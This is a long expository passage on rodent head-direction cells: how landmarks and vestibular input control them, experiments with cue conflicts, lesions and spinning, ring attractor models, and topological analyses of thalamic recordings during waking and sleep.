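If head-direction cells use landmarks to represent heading in stable surroundings, a landmark that keeps moving should lose its influence on them. Knierim and colleagues (1995) tested this using a grey cylinder with a card covering 90° of its wall. Skaggs and colleagues, who included members of the same team, describe the design. During training, the experimenters disoriented half of the rats each time before putting them in the cylinder, so the card's direction changed from day to day relative to those rats' internal sense of direction. They did not disorient the other half during training, but they disoriented all the rats before each recording session.

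The card controlled thalamic head-direction cells much less strongly in the rats that had trained while disoriented. In a typical session, one cell's preferred direction drifted about 67° over a few minutes, from west to south-south-west, although the card had not moved. A neighbouring cell, whose spikes had leaked into the same recording, drifted with it. According to Muller and colleagues, the firing of place cells drifted along with the preferred directions. The card's influence also weakened over repeated sessions in rats that had trained without being disoriented, but this took longer.

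The model in the same paper offers an explanation. It adds visual cells to the ring of head-direction cells. Each visual cell fires when a particular feature lies at a particular angle from the rat's nose, and it has a weak connection to every head-direction cell. The strength W of a connection changes according to the rule

ΔW = a × (W_max × f(r) − W) × v

where v is the visual cell's firing rate, r is the head-direction cell's firing rate, a sets the speed of learning and W_max is the greatest possible strength. The function f is high when the head-direction cell fires strongly and low when it is nearly silent. Nothing changes while the visual cell is silent. While it fires, each connection moves toward a strength that depends on how active its head-direction cell is.

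In the model, one visual cell fires when the card is straight ahead. If the card is far away and always lies at 30° according to the rat's internal direction, this cell fires only when the 30° head-direction cells are active, and it forms strong connections to them alone. Later, seeing the card ahead will move the bump to 30°. If disorientation has made the card's direction random, the visual cell fires equally often with every head-direction cell, so its connections all end up weak and equal and don't move the bump. The model also predicts that a landmark at the edge of a cylinder will gain firmer control than the same landmark halfway to the centre, because the direction of the landmark at the edge varies less as the rat walks around.

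McNaughton, Barnes and colleagues describe the wider view behind this model, in which the internal map takes its scale from self-motion and views of landmarks become attached to it later by association. On this view, a landmark gains influence over the map because it has been consistent with the rat's own movements in the past.

Not every experiment has found that stable experience is necessary. Dudchenko, Goodridge and Taube (1997), in *The effects of disorientation on visual landmark control*, disoriented their rats before and after every recording session, yet the head-direction cells' preferred directions still turned correspondingly with the card in 13 of 15 sessions. On a maze with eight arms, they turned with a landmark in 7 of 9. The researchers concluded that a landmark may not need a history of stability to gain control of the cells. The conflict with Knierim's experiment is partly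 one of degree. By Knight and colleagues' account, the cells in that experiment that followed the card did so to within 15° in both groups of rats, and disorientation in training mainly made cells more likely to stop following it altogether.

Another experiment in Knight and colleagues' review favours learning. Rats saw an unfamiliar card for either one minute or eight, and the experimenters then disoriented them and turned the card by 90°. After one minute's experience, the cells' rotation fell short of the card's by about 45° on average, though individual cells varied. After eight minutes the shortfall was about 20°, similar to that for a familiar card. The comparison included only 13 cells, but it fits the idea that a card gains control of the cells as it agrees with the rat's movements over a period of minutes.

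It is harder to say how long self-motion alone can keep a cell's preferred direction stable. In the dark, postsubicular and anterodorsal cells kept their preferred directions for up to 16 minutes, the longest period Muller and colleagues cite. They took this as a sign that some non-visual cue was correcting the heading summed from self-motion. In the laterodorsal thalamus, a neighbouring nucleus, cells' preferred directions stayed stable for only two or three minutes in the dark and then began to rotate. These cells' tuning in the dark also depended on how long the room lights had been on before the trial. It was poor after 2 or 10 seconds of light, but after 30 seconds it was nearly as sharp as in the light.

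Besides resetting the self-motion system, landmarks seem to adjust its gain, which is the ratio of the change in the internal map to the movement the system registers. With a gain of 0.9, a full turn of the head would move the bump by only 324°, an error of 36° per lap. Jayakumar, Sueoka and colleagues (2025), in *Synchronized path-integration recalibration but distinct landmark-control dynamics*, recorded head-direction cells and place cells together while the gain recalibrated to match movement relative to external cues. The two populations recalibrated in synchrony, although landmarks controlled them with different dynamics. Skaggs and colleagues had predicted that experience would change the influence of vision but not that of the vestibular organs. The new result counts against a strict version of that prediction, though gain depends on every self-motion signal, not only the vestibular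 one. It is also another reason to doubt that the cells represent only a sum of turns, since such a sum would not need to match anything outside the animal.

### Conflicts from 20° to 180°

In most of these experiments, the landmark conflicted with the rat's own sense of direction by a single angle, often 90°, but Knight and colleagues varied the angle. A rat foraged on a dark round platform 1.2 m across, with a bright spot on the translucent wall as its only conspicuous landmark. After four minutes the light went off, and ten seconds later another came on at a different place. Each session had five such four-minute periods, alternating between the two positions. The rat stayed on the platform throughout, so its own movements and any smells on the surface remained consistent with the first position. The angle between the lights was 20° in the first session and rose by 20° with each further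 session, usually on the next day. Knight and colleagues recorded 17 head-direction cells from six rats, one to three cells at a time.

| Angle between the lights | Mean shift of the cells | Shift as a share of the angle |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 12.8° | 64% |
| 40° | 19.8° | 49% |
| 60° | 42.6° | 71% |
| 80° | 60.4° | 75% |
| 100° | 73.1° | 73% |
| 120° | 91.3° | 76% |
| 140° | 70.3° | 50% |
| 160° | 48.7° | 30% |
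| 180° | 30.9° | 17% |

At every angle, the cells shifted, but by less or more than the full angle, so they followed neither the light alone nor the rat's movements and the stationary smells alone. The share in the last column is roughly constant from 60° to 120° and then falls sharply. It would have stayed constant throughout if the cells took a weighted average of the two directions with fixed weights.

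In most rats, individual cells settled at intermediate directions, so the intermediate average did not come from mixing trials on which the cells followed the light with trials on which they did not. In one rat, the cells switched more abruptly. The shift was about the same in the last two minutes of each period as over the whole period, so the cells had settled within two minutes and were not still shifting toward the light.

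Every rat met the angles in the same order, so the large conflicts in the table came after days of smaller ones, and either the size of the conflict or this earlier experience could explain why the light lost control. Knight's team therefore tested three new rats at 140° from the start. Their cells turned nearly all the way with the light, significantly further than those of the experienced rats at the same angle. The sample was only five cells in seven sessions, and the confidence interval ran from 54° short of the light to 26° beyond it. The experienced rats, unlike the new ones, had also taken part in an earlier experiment in which the enclosures rotated from trial to trial. Even so, the light's loss of control after 120° seems to depend at least as much on what the rats had learned about the light as on the size of the conflict. Testing naive rats at every angle would separate the two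 effects.

Three rats in the main experiment also had probe trials in which the light moved anticlockwise instead of the usual clockwise. If the rats had learned a new fixed angle between the light and their internal direction, the cells' preferred directions should now have turned farther than the light. They fell short by about as much as before. The rats seem to have learned that the light was unreliable rather than that it had a new bearing.

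A ring attractor does not easily explain a compromise. In the usual model, the visual input pulls the bump until the bump is centred on it, so a light that can move the bump at all should eventually move it the whole way. Page and colleagues built a model in which the light's connections to the ring change during the pull. When the light appears at a new angle, it starts to pull the bump toward the corresponding point. As the bump moves, the active visual cells strengthen their connections to the head-direction cells it passes over, and older connections weaken. The point that the light excites most therefore shifts back toward the bump, and the two meet partway. In one simulated conflict of 80°, the bump settled after 65.9°, compared with 60.4° in the real cells. With learning switched off, the bump always moved the whole way unless the conflict was exactly 180°, when the pulls from the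 two sides balanced and it did not move.

This mechanism initially alters only the connections to cells that the bump has passed over, whereas real preferred directions all shift together. Letting the simulated animal turn on the spot solved this. Its movements drove the bump around the ring at the same speed as the visual input, so their new offset stayed constant and the connections to each cell in turn adjusted to it. The simulated cells also followed the light more fully when Page and colleagues strengthened the visual connections, and this is how they explain the results from naive rats. Because they designed the model to reproduce these data, its good fit shows that a ring can produce this kind of compromise, but not that the rat's ring does.

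The compromise shows that neither the sight of the light nor the sum of turns fully accounts for the firing, since each specifies a direction and the cells adopted neither. The natural interpretation is that the cells signal a single quantity, such as heading in the surroundings, about which both sources provide evidence. But the model also shows that a network can stop partway for purely mechanical reasons, so intermediate directions alone don't establish that the brain is estimating anything. Evidence that the compromise depends on how reliable each source is would be more persuasive. In her thesis, Knight found that the cells' directions depended on reliability, but their firing rates and tuning widths did not. The cells might therefore signal a best estimate of heading without indicating how uncertain it is.

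### Cells that stayed with the room and cells with two directions

Some directional cells do not follow a dominant card. Chen and colleagues (1994) recorded 41 directional cells in the posterior cortex of rats on an eight-arm maze surrounded by one white card and three black ones. Muller and colleagues report in their summary of the results that when the cards moved, 24% of the cells shifted their preferred direction with the white card, 61% kept the same preferred direction relative to the room, and 15% changed in complicated ways, often gaining another peak. With four black cards, preferred directions generally stayed fixed relative to the room.

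Most of the cells behaved just as a magnetic compass would, so the 1996 elimination argument does not apply to them. Separate evidence against a magnetic explanation comes from 11 of the cells, which the experimenters tested while turning the rat on a small platform at the centre of the maze. Six never showed significant tuning there and only two stayed tuned throughout, although the magnetic field had not changed. The rats may instead have used fixed features of the room or their own movements on the maze, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these. Muller and colleagues concluded that posterior cortical cells do not closely resemble those in the postsubiculum and thalamus. The cortical cells also have broader tuning and a higher background firing rate.

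Jacob and colleagues (2017) found a stranger pattern in the retrosplenial cortex, part of that posterior region. Zhang, Grieves and Jeffery (2022) reused the apparatus and describe it in *Environment Symmetry Drives a Multidirectional Code in Rat Retrosplenial Cortex*. Two boxes of 120 by 60 cm share a long wall with a doorway in the middle. One box has a white card at its north end and the other at its south end, so each looks like the other turned by 180°. One smells of lemon and the other of vanilla, which is enough for ordinary head-direction cells to keep the same preferred direction in both.

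Other cells in the same area had two preferred directions. *Intrinsic Bipolar Head‐Direction Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex* distinguishes two types in Jacob's data. Between-compartment cells followed the cards, firing in one direction in one box and in the opposite direction in the other. Within-compartment cells fired in both directions in each box. Page and Jeffery (2018), in *Landmark-Based Updating of the Head Direction System by Retrosplenial Cortex*, add that both types lost their directional tuning in an open field.

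Zhang and colleagues tested whether the symmetry of the surroundings was responsible. They added an apparatus of four connected square boxes, each a quarter-turn from the next. To detect symmetry, they correlated each cell's tuning curve with rotated copies of itself. A curve with two opposite peaks matches itself after a half-turn but not a quarter-turn, while one with four evenly spaced peaks matches after every quarter-turn. Many cells had two peaks in the two-box apparatus, and many had four in the four-box one. In circular arenas, cells of this kind had one broad peak, whereas those in Jacob's open field lost their tuning. The four-peaked pattern persisted in some sessions where the researchers removed the cards, switched off the lights and disoriented the rats before putting them back, so it can't have been a direct response to the cards.

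A between-compartment cell can still be said to encode a heading, relative to a zero direction that each box sets separately. Taube and Burton's cells also changed preferred direction at a doorway. In the two-box apparatus, however, the ordinary head-direction cells next to the two-peaked ones did not change, so one patch of cortex contained two reference directions at once. A within-compartment cell is harder to describe as encoding heading. It fires when the rat faces either of two opposite directions, so it can signal at most an axis.

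These cells also show how much the standard claims depend on which cells researchers select. A common measure of tuning treats each spike as an arrow of length one, pointing in the direction the animal faced, and takes the length of the average arrow. Zhang's team required a length above 0.26 for an ordinary head-direction cell. Two equal and opposite peaks cancel to a length near zero, so a survey that used this measure alone would discard such cells as untuned. A survey in a cylinder with one card would also lack anything to produce two peaks. The rule that all head-direction cells turn together therefore holds for a class that researchers define partly by its single peak. *Non-rhythmic head-direction cells in the parahippocampal region* likewise describes directional cells that can shift independently of the classic ones.

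The classic cells seem robust to this sort of layout. Smith, Wood and Dudchenko (2021), in *The stimulus control of local enclosures and barriers*, recorded 54 head-direction cells from the entorhinal cortex and the region around the subiculum while rats explored four compartments. The cells kept similar preferred directions in all four, even when the compartments faced different ways. The landmark-bound cells may help explain the classic ones, because the ring models need an input that carries the direction of a landmark. *Non-rhythmic head-direction cells* suggests that landmarks may gain control over the head-direction signal in areas that contain both kinds of cell.

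### Running forward while moving backward

All the conflicts so far concerned the reference direction, but *Rat thalamic neurons encode complex combinations of heading and movement directions* put heading in conflict with direction of travel. The researchers fixed each rat's head to a frame on a moving stage, with a treadmill under its feet, and carried it around a figure-of-eight track at 20 cm per second. In control runs, the rat ran forward as the stage carried it forward. In conflict runs, it faced the other way, so it ran forward while travelling tail first. Its legs then indicated forward movement while its eyes and vestibular organs indicated backward movement.

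The team recorded 222 neurons in the anterodorsal and laterodorsal thalamus, and 55 of them fired differently along the north–south stretches depending on direction. Fifteen followed heading whether the rat travelled forward or backward, 18 followed the direction of travel whichever way the rat faced, and 13 depended on both. Some of those 13 responded to direction only when the rat moved forward, and others only when it moved backward. Some neurons also fired for a direction on one route of the figure of eight but not the other.

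More of these neurons appeared to encode travel than heading, in a region that researchers regard as central to the head-direction system. But the researchers selected any neuron that distinguished two opposite directions and did not measure tuning around the full circle, so the 18 travel neurons may not be head-direction cells. The statistical test could also misclassify neurons, since it counted a neuron as purely heading-related when an effect of travel failed to reach significance over a few laps. The rats had trained on backward runs for five days beforehand, and the researchers suggest that the thalamus may extract direction of travel when heading no longer predicts where the animal will end up. They cite a study of entorhinal head-direction cells that found tuning only to heading. To learn whether the classic thalamic cells switch from heading to travel, an experimenter would have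 to identify them first in a freely walking rat and then carry the same rat backward.

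## Destroying the vestibular organs

Turning the card changes what a rat sees but not its sense of its own movement. Stackman and Taube (1997), in *Firing Properties of Head Direction Cells in the Rat Anterior Thalamic Nucleus*, instead left the card on the wall and destroyed the vestibular organs, which lie in the inner ear and sense head movements. A cell that responded only to the sight of the card should have kept its tuning.

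### From head turns to a heading

Each inner ear has three semicircular canals, which sense rotation, and two otolith organs, which sense linear acceleration and tilt relative to gravity. The canals are loops filled with fluid. The textbook chapter *The Vestibular System* explains that when the head turns, the fluid lags behind and bends fine hairs on the sensory cells, which excites or inhibits the cells depending on the direction of bending. A left turn excites the cells of the left ear's horizontal canal and inhibits those of the right ear's, so the difference between the two ears' signals indicates which way the head is turning.

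The canals respond to angular acceleration, but during short natural turns their output is roughly proportional to the speed of the turn. During a long turn at constant speed, the fluid in the canals catches up with the head and the signal fades.

To get from speed to heading, the brain has to add up the turns:

heading now = heading at the start + sum of (angular velocity × length of each time step)

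A turn at 90° per second that lasts half a second adds 45° to the estimated heading. Any error in the velocity also enters the sum and stays there. A constant error of 0.1° per second makes the estimate wrong by 6° after one minute and 60° after ten. Random errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows with the square root of the time, but summing does not remove it.

Real cells drift at comparable rates. *Head Direction Cell Activity in Mice* (Yoder and Taube, 2009) gives an average drift of 0.061° per second, or nearly 4° a minute, for blindfolded rats. In normal mice in the dark, 11 of 19 cells drifted about twice as fast. The other eight drifted at about 1.5° per second, or a full circle in about four minutes.

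### Eight cells before and after

Stackman and Taube used 11 rats. In five of them, they found eight head-direction cells in the anterior thalamus and confirmed that each followed a 90° turn of the card. They then injected sodium arsanilate, a poison that kills the sensory hair cells, through both eardrums. To check that the poison had worked, they laid each rat on its back and touched a sheet of Plexiglas to its feet. A rat without vestibular function stays on its back instead of righting itself at once as a healthy rat would.

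All eight cells lost their directional tuning between 1 and 24 hours after the injection, at about the same time as the rats lost vestibular function. The shape of each cell's spikes stayed the same, so the wire was probably still recording the same cell. The cells also kept firing. Four days after the injection, the mean firing rate of the six cells in the comparison had not changed significantly, though six cells are too few to rule out a moderate change. Their background rate had more than doubled, as it must if a cell spreads the same number of spikes over all headings, but with so few cells this increase was not significant.

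The cells also stopped responding to how fast the rat turned its head. Before the lesion, they had fired faster during faster turns.

Four more rats received the poison during the operation to implant the electrodes. Over several months, the researchers moved the electrodes through the anterior thalamus and found no head-direction cells. The last two rats received salt water instead of poison, and both had normal head-direction cells.

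The rats' behaviour recovered slightly over three months, but no cell recorded in that time was directional. The researchers followed the original cells for only about a week before moving the electrodes, so the lack of recovery is a finding about the population rather than about individual cells. *Vestibular pathways involved in cognition* takes it to show that the other senses can't make up for the lost vestibular signal.

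### Movement, posture and hearing

The poison also changed how the rats moved, which could have disturbed the cells indirectly, so Stackman and Taube measured how far and how fast each rat moved. Both measures dropped one hour after the injection, were normal at 24 hours, rose slightly at 48 and were normal again at 96. These changes in movement don't fit the timing of the loss of tuning. Most of the cells still had some tuning at one hour, when the rats moved least, and none had any at 96 hours, when distance and speed were normal.

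By then the rats were making fewer slow head turns, although the total number of turns had not changed significantly. Thalamic cells normally fire faster during fast turns, so this shift should have raised their peak firing rates. Stackman and Taube acknowledge that abnormal movements might still have sent the cells abnormal motor signals.

The control for posture is weaker. Poisoned rats hold their heads tilted back, and the argument that this did not matter relies on the informal tilt tests of 1990, which were done on postsubicular cells in rats with working otoliths.

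Hearing is the least well controlled of the three. Arsanilate also damages the cochlea, and the treated rats seemed less sensitive to sound. In the rats given salt water, piercing the eardrum did not harm the head-direction cells, but those rats could still hear, so they don't control for deafness. A better argument against hearing loss as the cause is that sights influence head-direction cells more than sounds do, and the rats' visual surroundings had not changed. *The vestibular contribution to the head direction signal and navigation* (Yoder and Taube, 2014) also lists a study in which researchers found no head-direction cells in mice that lack horizontal canals.

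### The burst cells

In the nine poisoned rats, Stackman and Taube found 27 cells of a kind they had never seen in a healthy rat. These cells fired in bursts of 20 to 40 spikes, two to five times a minute, at seemingly random headings. Eleven appeared on wires that had earlier picked up head-direction cells. But none of the five cells whose decline the paper illustrates became a burst cell while the researchers were following it, and they concluded that the bursts did not seem to come from damaged head-direction cells. *The anterior thalamus provides a subcortical circuit supporting memory and spatial navigation* suggests instead that head-direction cells may change their physiology when they lose vestibular input.

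A burst cell might still have a preferred direction that keeps moving. To test this, Stackman and Taube divided each eight-minute session into five-second periods and compared the cell's firing rate with the rat's average head direction in each period. A steady drift would appear as a peak in firing rate that moved gradually around the circle. They found no such pattern.

The test would have detected the drift seen in the mice in the dark, which covers less than 8° in five seconds. It could easily have missed a preferred direction that moved quickly or whenever the rat turned, because a foraging rat can face many directions in five seconds and the average hides them. Recording two such cells at once is a better test.

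### Plugged canals

Arsanilate has another drawback. The vestibular nerve fires steadily even when the head is still, and killing the hair cells disrupts this steady input as well as the response to movement. The thalamic cells might have needed the steady input simply to work properly, whatever it signalled.

Stackman and Taube thought this unlikely because of results from other animals. Neurons in the brainstem's vestibular nuclei regain their spontaneous firing after they lose input from the ear. In guinea pigs with damage on one side, this happened within a week, but the neurons on that side did not regain their response to rotation. That could explain why the rats' cells stayed untuned for months. It explains the first 24 hours less well, because the spontaneous firing may not yet have recovered by then.

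In *Disruption of the head direction cell signal after occlusion of the semicircular canals*, Muir and colleagues (2009) plugged the canals of chinchillas on both sides, which blocks the response to rotation without altering the nerve's steady input. They found head-direction cells in intact chinchillas but none after the plugging. Instead, they found bursty cells, whose bursts resembled those of head-direction cells but were unrelated to the animal's heading.

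Muir's team also recorded pairs of these cells and found that the order in which the two cells fired depended on which way the animal was turning, as a ring attractor predicts. Suppose cell B sits 60° clockwise of cell A on the ring. A bump moving clockwise passes A before B, and one moving anticlockwise passes B first. Two cells firing at random would not be expected to follow this pattern. Muir and colleagues concluded that the bursty cells were disrupted head-direction cells. On their account, the network can still produce activity without the canals, but needs them to keep that activity aligned with the animal's heading.

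The result also implies that something other than the canals was still moving the bump in the correct direction. Motor commands, the neck muscles and the movement of the visual scene could each have supplied the signal. A bump that moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount would destroy a tuning curve. If the bump moves only 0.6° for each degree that the head turns, an animal that keeps turning one way must turn 600° to bring it back to the same cell. A cell that first fires when the head points to 0° will next fire at 240°, then at 120°. Real errors would be less regular, and over eight minutes the cell's spikes would be scattered around the whole circle.

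### Mice without otoliths

The otoliths matter for direction in the horizontal plane because the brain needs to know which way is down to interpret signals from the canals, which sense rotation relative to the head. Turning the head from side to side produces much the same canal signal whether the animal is upright or on its back, but only the upright animal's turn is a simple change of heading.

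Yoder and Taube tested this in a strain of mice called *tilted*, which are born without otoconia, the tiny crystals that make the otolith organs sensitive to gravity. To confirm the defect, they dropped each mouse into water from 10 cm above the surface. Normal mice surfaced and swam upright, but the mutants rolled over and swam upside down underwater in a spiral, and the researchers usually had to rescue them.

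In the anterodorsal thalamus, 24 of 109 cells (22%) in the normal mice were head-direction cells, compared with 9 of 79 (11%) in the mutants. The mutants' tuning was also weaker and tended to fade over a day. The table shows how many of these cells were still directional in the three sessions with the card in its standard place.

| Session | Normal mice | *Tilted* mice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 of 24 | 9 of 9 |
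| Third | 19 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
| Fifth | 17 of 19 | 3 of 8 |

When the experimenters turned the card by 90° in the second session, the preferred directions of the mutants' cells turned by 86° on average, compared with 60° in normal mice. A landmark can therefore control a signal that is losing its tuning. The experimenters disoriented every mouse before each session by rotating it in a closed container, and the mutants may have recovered less well.

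Yoder and Taube counted 13 bursty cells in the mutants and only 3 in the normal mice. One of the mutants' bursty cells had been significantly directional the day before, which is direct evidence that a head-direction cell can turn into a bursty one. They also recorded two pairs of bursty cells in one mouse, which made 13 turns during one recording and 9 during the other. The order of firing matched the direction of the turn in all 22. If the order had been random on each turn, the chance of a perfect match in both pairs would have been about one in a million.

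These mice still had their canals, so the bump's response to turns is less surprising than in the chinchillas. But Yoder and Taube warned in a later review that being born without working otoliths may alter the canals' signals too. The mutants' weak tuning might then come partly from a faulty measure of rotation, rather than entirely from the missing sense of gravity.

### Spinning a rat with healthy ears

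A long spin at constant speed stops the semicircular canals from signaling rotation without damaging them. In *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells*, Grieves, Shinder and colleagues (2022) recorded 71 cells in the anterodorsal thalamus across three experiments. They spun rats both in the light and blindfolded in the dark. In the first experiment, they turned a platform back and forth with the rat free to move on it. In the second, they turned the platform in one direction for a minute at about 260° per second. In the third, a motor turned rats with their heads fixed at about 186° per second.

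The cells' mean firing rates did not change, but their tuning weakened, more so at higher speeds. Their preferred directions stayed close to their usual values in the light but wandered when rats moved freely in the dark. After the platform stopped, these cells regained most of their tuning within two minutes, even in the dark, but their new preferred directions were at random angles to the old ones. The ring had apparently recovered its bump but not its reference direction.

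In the rats with fixed heads, the cells' preferred directions slipped in the direction of rotation during the first six turns in the dark, by 4 to 5° per second, or roughly 8 to 10° per turn. This is what would happen if the canals' signal was fading and the network underestimated the speed of rotation as a result. The slip was about the same in the light.

When the motor stopped in the dark, the cells of these rats went on firing in three to five bursts. The first bursts were about two seconds apart, close to the time of one full turn, and the intervals then grew longer. A single cell would fire in this pattern if the bump of activity kept circling the ring and gradually slowed down. Grieves and colleagues estimated that the effect decayed with a time constant of 3.8 seconds, close to the 3.7 seconds measured for the rat's vestibular system. The bursts did not occur in the light or in rats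 that were free to move.

A person who steps off a spinning chair feels a similar illusion of turning. The rat's head was bolted in place, but its head-direction cells fired as though the head were still turning.

### Lost tuning or a loose bump

A single cell's tuning curve can flatten either because the bump of activity has dissolved and spread around the ring, or because the bump is intact but moves independently of the head. Grieves and colleagues allow for both when they write that activity in a disoriented rat shifts to different points on the ring or becomes distributed around it.

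The order of firing in the bursty pairs favours a moving bump, at least in chinchillas and *tilted* mice. The evidence from spinning rats is less clear. Grieves and colleagues recorded six pairs of cells in their second experiment, and the angle between the two preferred directions stayed close to normal in every condition except blindfolded spinning, where the result just missed significance. The cells also fired less in bursts during the spins, possibly because the bump had spread out. But the main measure of bursting counted spikes in one-second bins. At 260° per second a full turn takes 1.4 seconds, so each bin covers more than two-thirds of a turn, and an intact bump that swept past the cell on every turn would also have produced fairly even counts.

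Which of these happened matters a great deal for the content claim, but not for the correlation claim, because in both cases the firing no longer varies with heading. If activity has spread evenly around the ring, the cells signal no direction. If the bump is intact, the cells signal a definite direction at every moment, but usually the wrong one. This would be the kind of misrepresentation that a content claim has to allow for.

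We can call it an error only if we have some reason to think that a loose bump still represents heading. The best reason is that the mechanism seems to be working as usual but with bad input. It still moves the bump in the direction of the turn, and in the spun rats it tracked heading again when the spinning stopped. A clock that runs fast still represents the time for much the same reason. A sceptic could reply that the bump has stopped representing anything and merely moves. As with any drift, the animal's behaviour would be better evidence than more recordings.

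### What the loss of an input can show

Stackman and Taube's result is strong evidence against the landmark reading. The card was in its usual place and had controlled all eight cells a few days earlier, yet none of them stayed tuned to it. But the vestibular organs also drive the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves, so the poisoned rats may have had a blurred view of the card. In their review, Yoder and Taube doubt that blurred vision explains such rats' trouble navigating, because rats with the same lesion could still find a water cup in the corner of a box when landmarks were visible. The result also counts against a simple magnetic compass, since the earth's magnetic field had not changed.

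The card's failure to hold the bump in place is still puzzling, because landmarks kept the preferred directions stable in the spun rats and controlled the cells of the *tilted* mice. The learning rule that Skaggs and colleagues proposed suggests one explanation. When the bump moves erratically, a stationary card is as unreliable as a moving one, so it should lose control in the same way. If so, the card's influence should fade over minutes as the rat moves around, and should last longer if the rat spends the first day in the dark. Stackman and Taube's recordings, made at one hour and then a day later, are too far apart to test this.

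The lesion results fit equally well with the cells encoding heading and with the cells only adding up the rat's turns. A sum of turns would also become useless without the signal that measures them. The evidence against the cells only adding up turns comes from experiments in which a landmark resets the cells while the rat is keeping track of its own turns.

Knowing that a signal depends on an input doesn't tell us what the signal represents. Head-direction cells also need oxygen, but that doesn't mean they represent oxygen. The vestibular result is more specific, because the cells kept firing and lost only their relation to heading, but even a specific dependence doesn't establish what they represent. Suppose a navigator marks a ship's progress on paper, using an instrument that measures speed. If the instrument breaks, the marks will be wrong whether they record the ship's position or only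 the distance it has sailed, so the breakage doesn't show which of the two they record.

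## Finding the ring of activity without measuring heading

An experimenter recording two cells can see which one fires first, but needs to record many cells at once to see whether a single bump of activity passes over both. Recordings from many cells also let researchers test the ring attractor models without using the animal's measured heading. If the models are right, the cells' joint activity should form a ring.

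### How the ring holds a bump and moves it

In the model by Skaggs and colleagues, the connections among the head-direction cells hold the bump of activity together. These connections are the strongest in the network, so other inputs can move the bump but not break it up. Exciting the cells on one side of the bump moves it to that side, and a stronger input moves it faster.

Two groups of "rotation cells", one for right turns and one for left, supply this input. A right turn works as follows:

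1. The vestibular organs excite all the right-turn rotation cells.
2. A rotation cell fires only if the head-direction cell at the same point on the ring is also active, so only those at the bump respond.
3. They excite the head-direction cells just to the right of the bump.
4. The bump shifts to the right, a new set of rotation cells becomes active, and the cycle repeats until the turn ends.

Skaggs and colleagues suggested putting warm or cold water in the ear of a motionless animal to stimulate its vestibular organs. In the dark, the bump should circle the ring, and each cell should fire in periodic bursts. After a long spin, cells in head-fixed rats fired in bursts that look much like those predicted.

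Kechen Zhang (1996) worked out how a bump can move without changing shape. Let u be the input to the cell with preferred direction θ, f(u) its firing rate, and W the strength of the connection between two cells, which depends only on the angle between them. Then

τ ∂u/∂t = −u + (W + γW′) ∗ f(u)

where τ sets how quickly the cells respond, ∗ means adding up the contributions from the whole ring, W′ is the slope of W, and γ depends on how fast the head is turning. When γ is zero, the bump stays where it is. When the head turns, the term γW′ strengthens the connections on one side of each cell and weakens them on the other. The whole pattern then slides round at a speed of γ/τ, so its position is a running total of the turns.

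In Zhang's model, the turn signal moves the bump of activity by changing the connections between cells, whereas in Skaggs's model separate cells push the bump. Recordings may not easily distinguish the two. The zebrafish compass looked like a single ring but also contains two rings of shifter cells, and the bumps on all three rings can overlap perfectly.

Both models predict that the angle between any two cells' preferred directions never changes, because the connections determine which cells fire together and the inputs only determine where the bump sits. The pairs recorded in 1990 and soon afterwards kept the same angle when a card moved. But the preferred directions of unconnected cells would also rotate together if the cells all received the same information about the card and the rat's movements, so a better test removes that information.

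### Cells that keep their order in sleep

In 2015, a New York University team reported recordings from seven mice as they foraged and then slept for about five hours. Silicon probes in the anterodorsal thalamus recorded an average of 8.4 head-direction cells at once. In three of the mice, other probes recorded from the postsubiculum at the same time.

In waking mice, pairs of cells tended to fire together if their preferred directions were less than 60° apart, and tended not to if they were further apart. The same relation held in REM sleep and slow-wave sleep, across 907 pairs in the thalamus, 92 in the postsubiculum and 512 with one cell in each area. The bump drifted at about its waking speed in REM sleep and about ten times as fast in slow-wave sleep.

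The mice were asleep, so neither the sight of a landmark nor a turn of the head can have coordinated these cells. This counts against any account in which each cell separately detects something in the surroundings. It doesn't help decide whether the cells encode heading or only a sum of turns, since a ring could represent either.

The result also does not show where the ring is. Unlike the cells in Skaggs's model, thalamic head-direction cells do not excite one another, so the thalamus may receive its bump from the lateral mammillary nucleus or another area deeper in the brain. Thalamic activity predicted cortical cells' spikes better than cortical activity predicted thalamic cells' spikes, which suggests that the signal runs mainly from thalamus to cortex.

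The team followed the bump by applying each cell's waking tuning curve to its activity in sleep, and called the decoded direction a "virtual gaze". Calling it a gaze assumes that a cell that signals north when the mouse is awake still signals north when it is asleep. The preserved firing pattern is compatible with that assumption but does not test it.

### A loop in the thalamus

Khona and Fiete (*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, 2021) argue that researchers can now rigorously claim that the brain builds and uses attractor networks. Fiete's group had published some of the best evidence two years earlier, in a reanalysis of the thalamic recordings from New York that recovered the ring without using the mice's headings.

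If a probe records 20 cells, their firing rates at any moment are 20 numbers, which define a point in 20-dimensional space. Half an hour of recording produces thousands of points. These could spread out in many dimensions, because the mice varied their position, heading, speed and rate of turning. But if a single circular variable determines the firing, the points will lie close to a closed loop.

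To look for a loop, the researchers used persistent homology, a method from topology that grows a ball around every point in the cloud. As the balls merge, holes appear and then fill in. Noise produces many short-lived holes, but a true ring produces one that lasts over a wide range of ball sizes. After finding such a hole, they fitted a closed curve to the cloud and measured distance along it from an arbitrary starting point, scaled so that one lap was 360°. They then assigned each snapshot of activity the angle, α, of the nearest point on the curve.

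The points from waking mice formed a ring in all seven animals. In the session shown in most detail, α closely followed the measured head direction for 31 minutes. It accounted for about 94% of the covariation among the cells, compared with about 75% for the measured direction. The measured direction may have accounted for less because the camera was slightly wrong, the cells signalled past or future headings, or the mouse misjudged its heading.

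Measured heading did influence which animals the researchers analyzed in detail. These were three mice whose decoded and measured directions differed by less than about 29° (root mean square), in sessions with 9 to 50 cells. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* also reports a one-dimensional ring in waking and REM sleep. Its data were published recordings from the same laboratory, so it tests the method more than it tests whether the result holds in other animals.

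Cells that merely relayed heading from elsewhere would also produce a ring in the data, so the ring alone does not show that the network is an attractor. Fiete's group therefore examined REM sleep, where the points fell on nearly the same ring as in waking. When the activity left the ring, it tended to return, as expected if the connections favour a single bump. No position on the ring seemed to attract the activity more than any other.

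In REM sleep the angle α wandered at random. In one mouse its variance grew by 1.1 squared radians per second, so α typically moved about 1.05 radians (60°) in one second. The variance grew 20 to 50 times faster than it would in a model ring where each cell had its own independent noise. Such noise mostly pushes activity off the ring, and the connections between cells pull it back. During REM sleep, the ring therefore seems to receive an input that pushes the bump of activity around it about as strongly as head turns do in a waking mouse.

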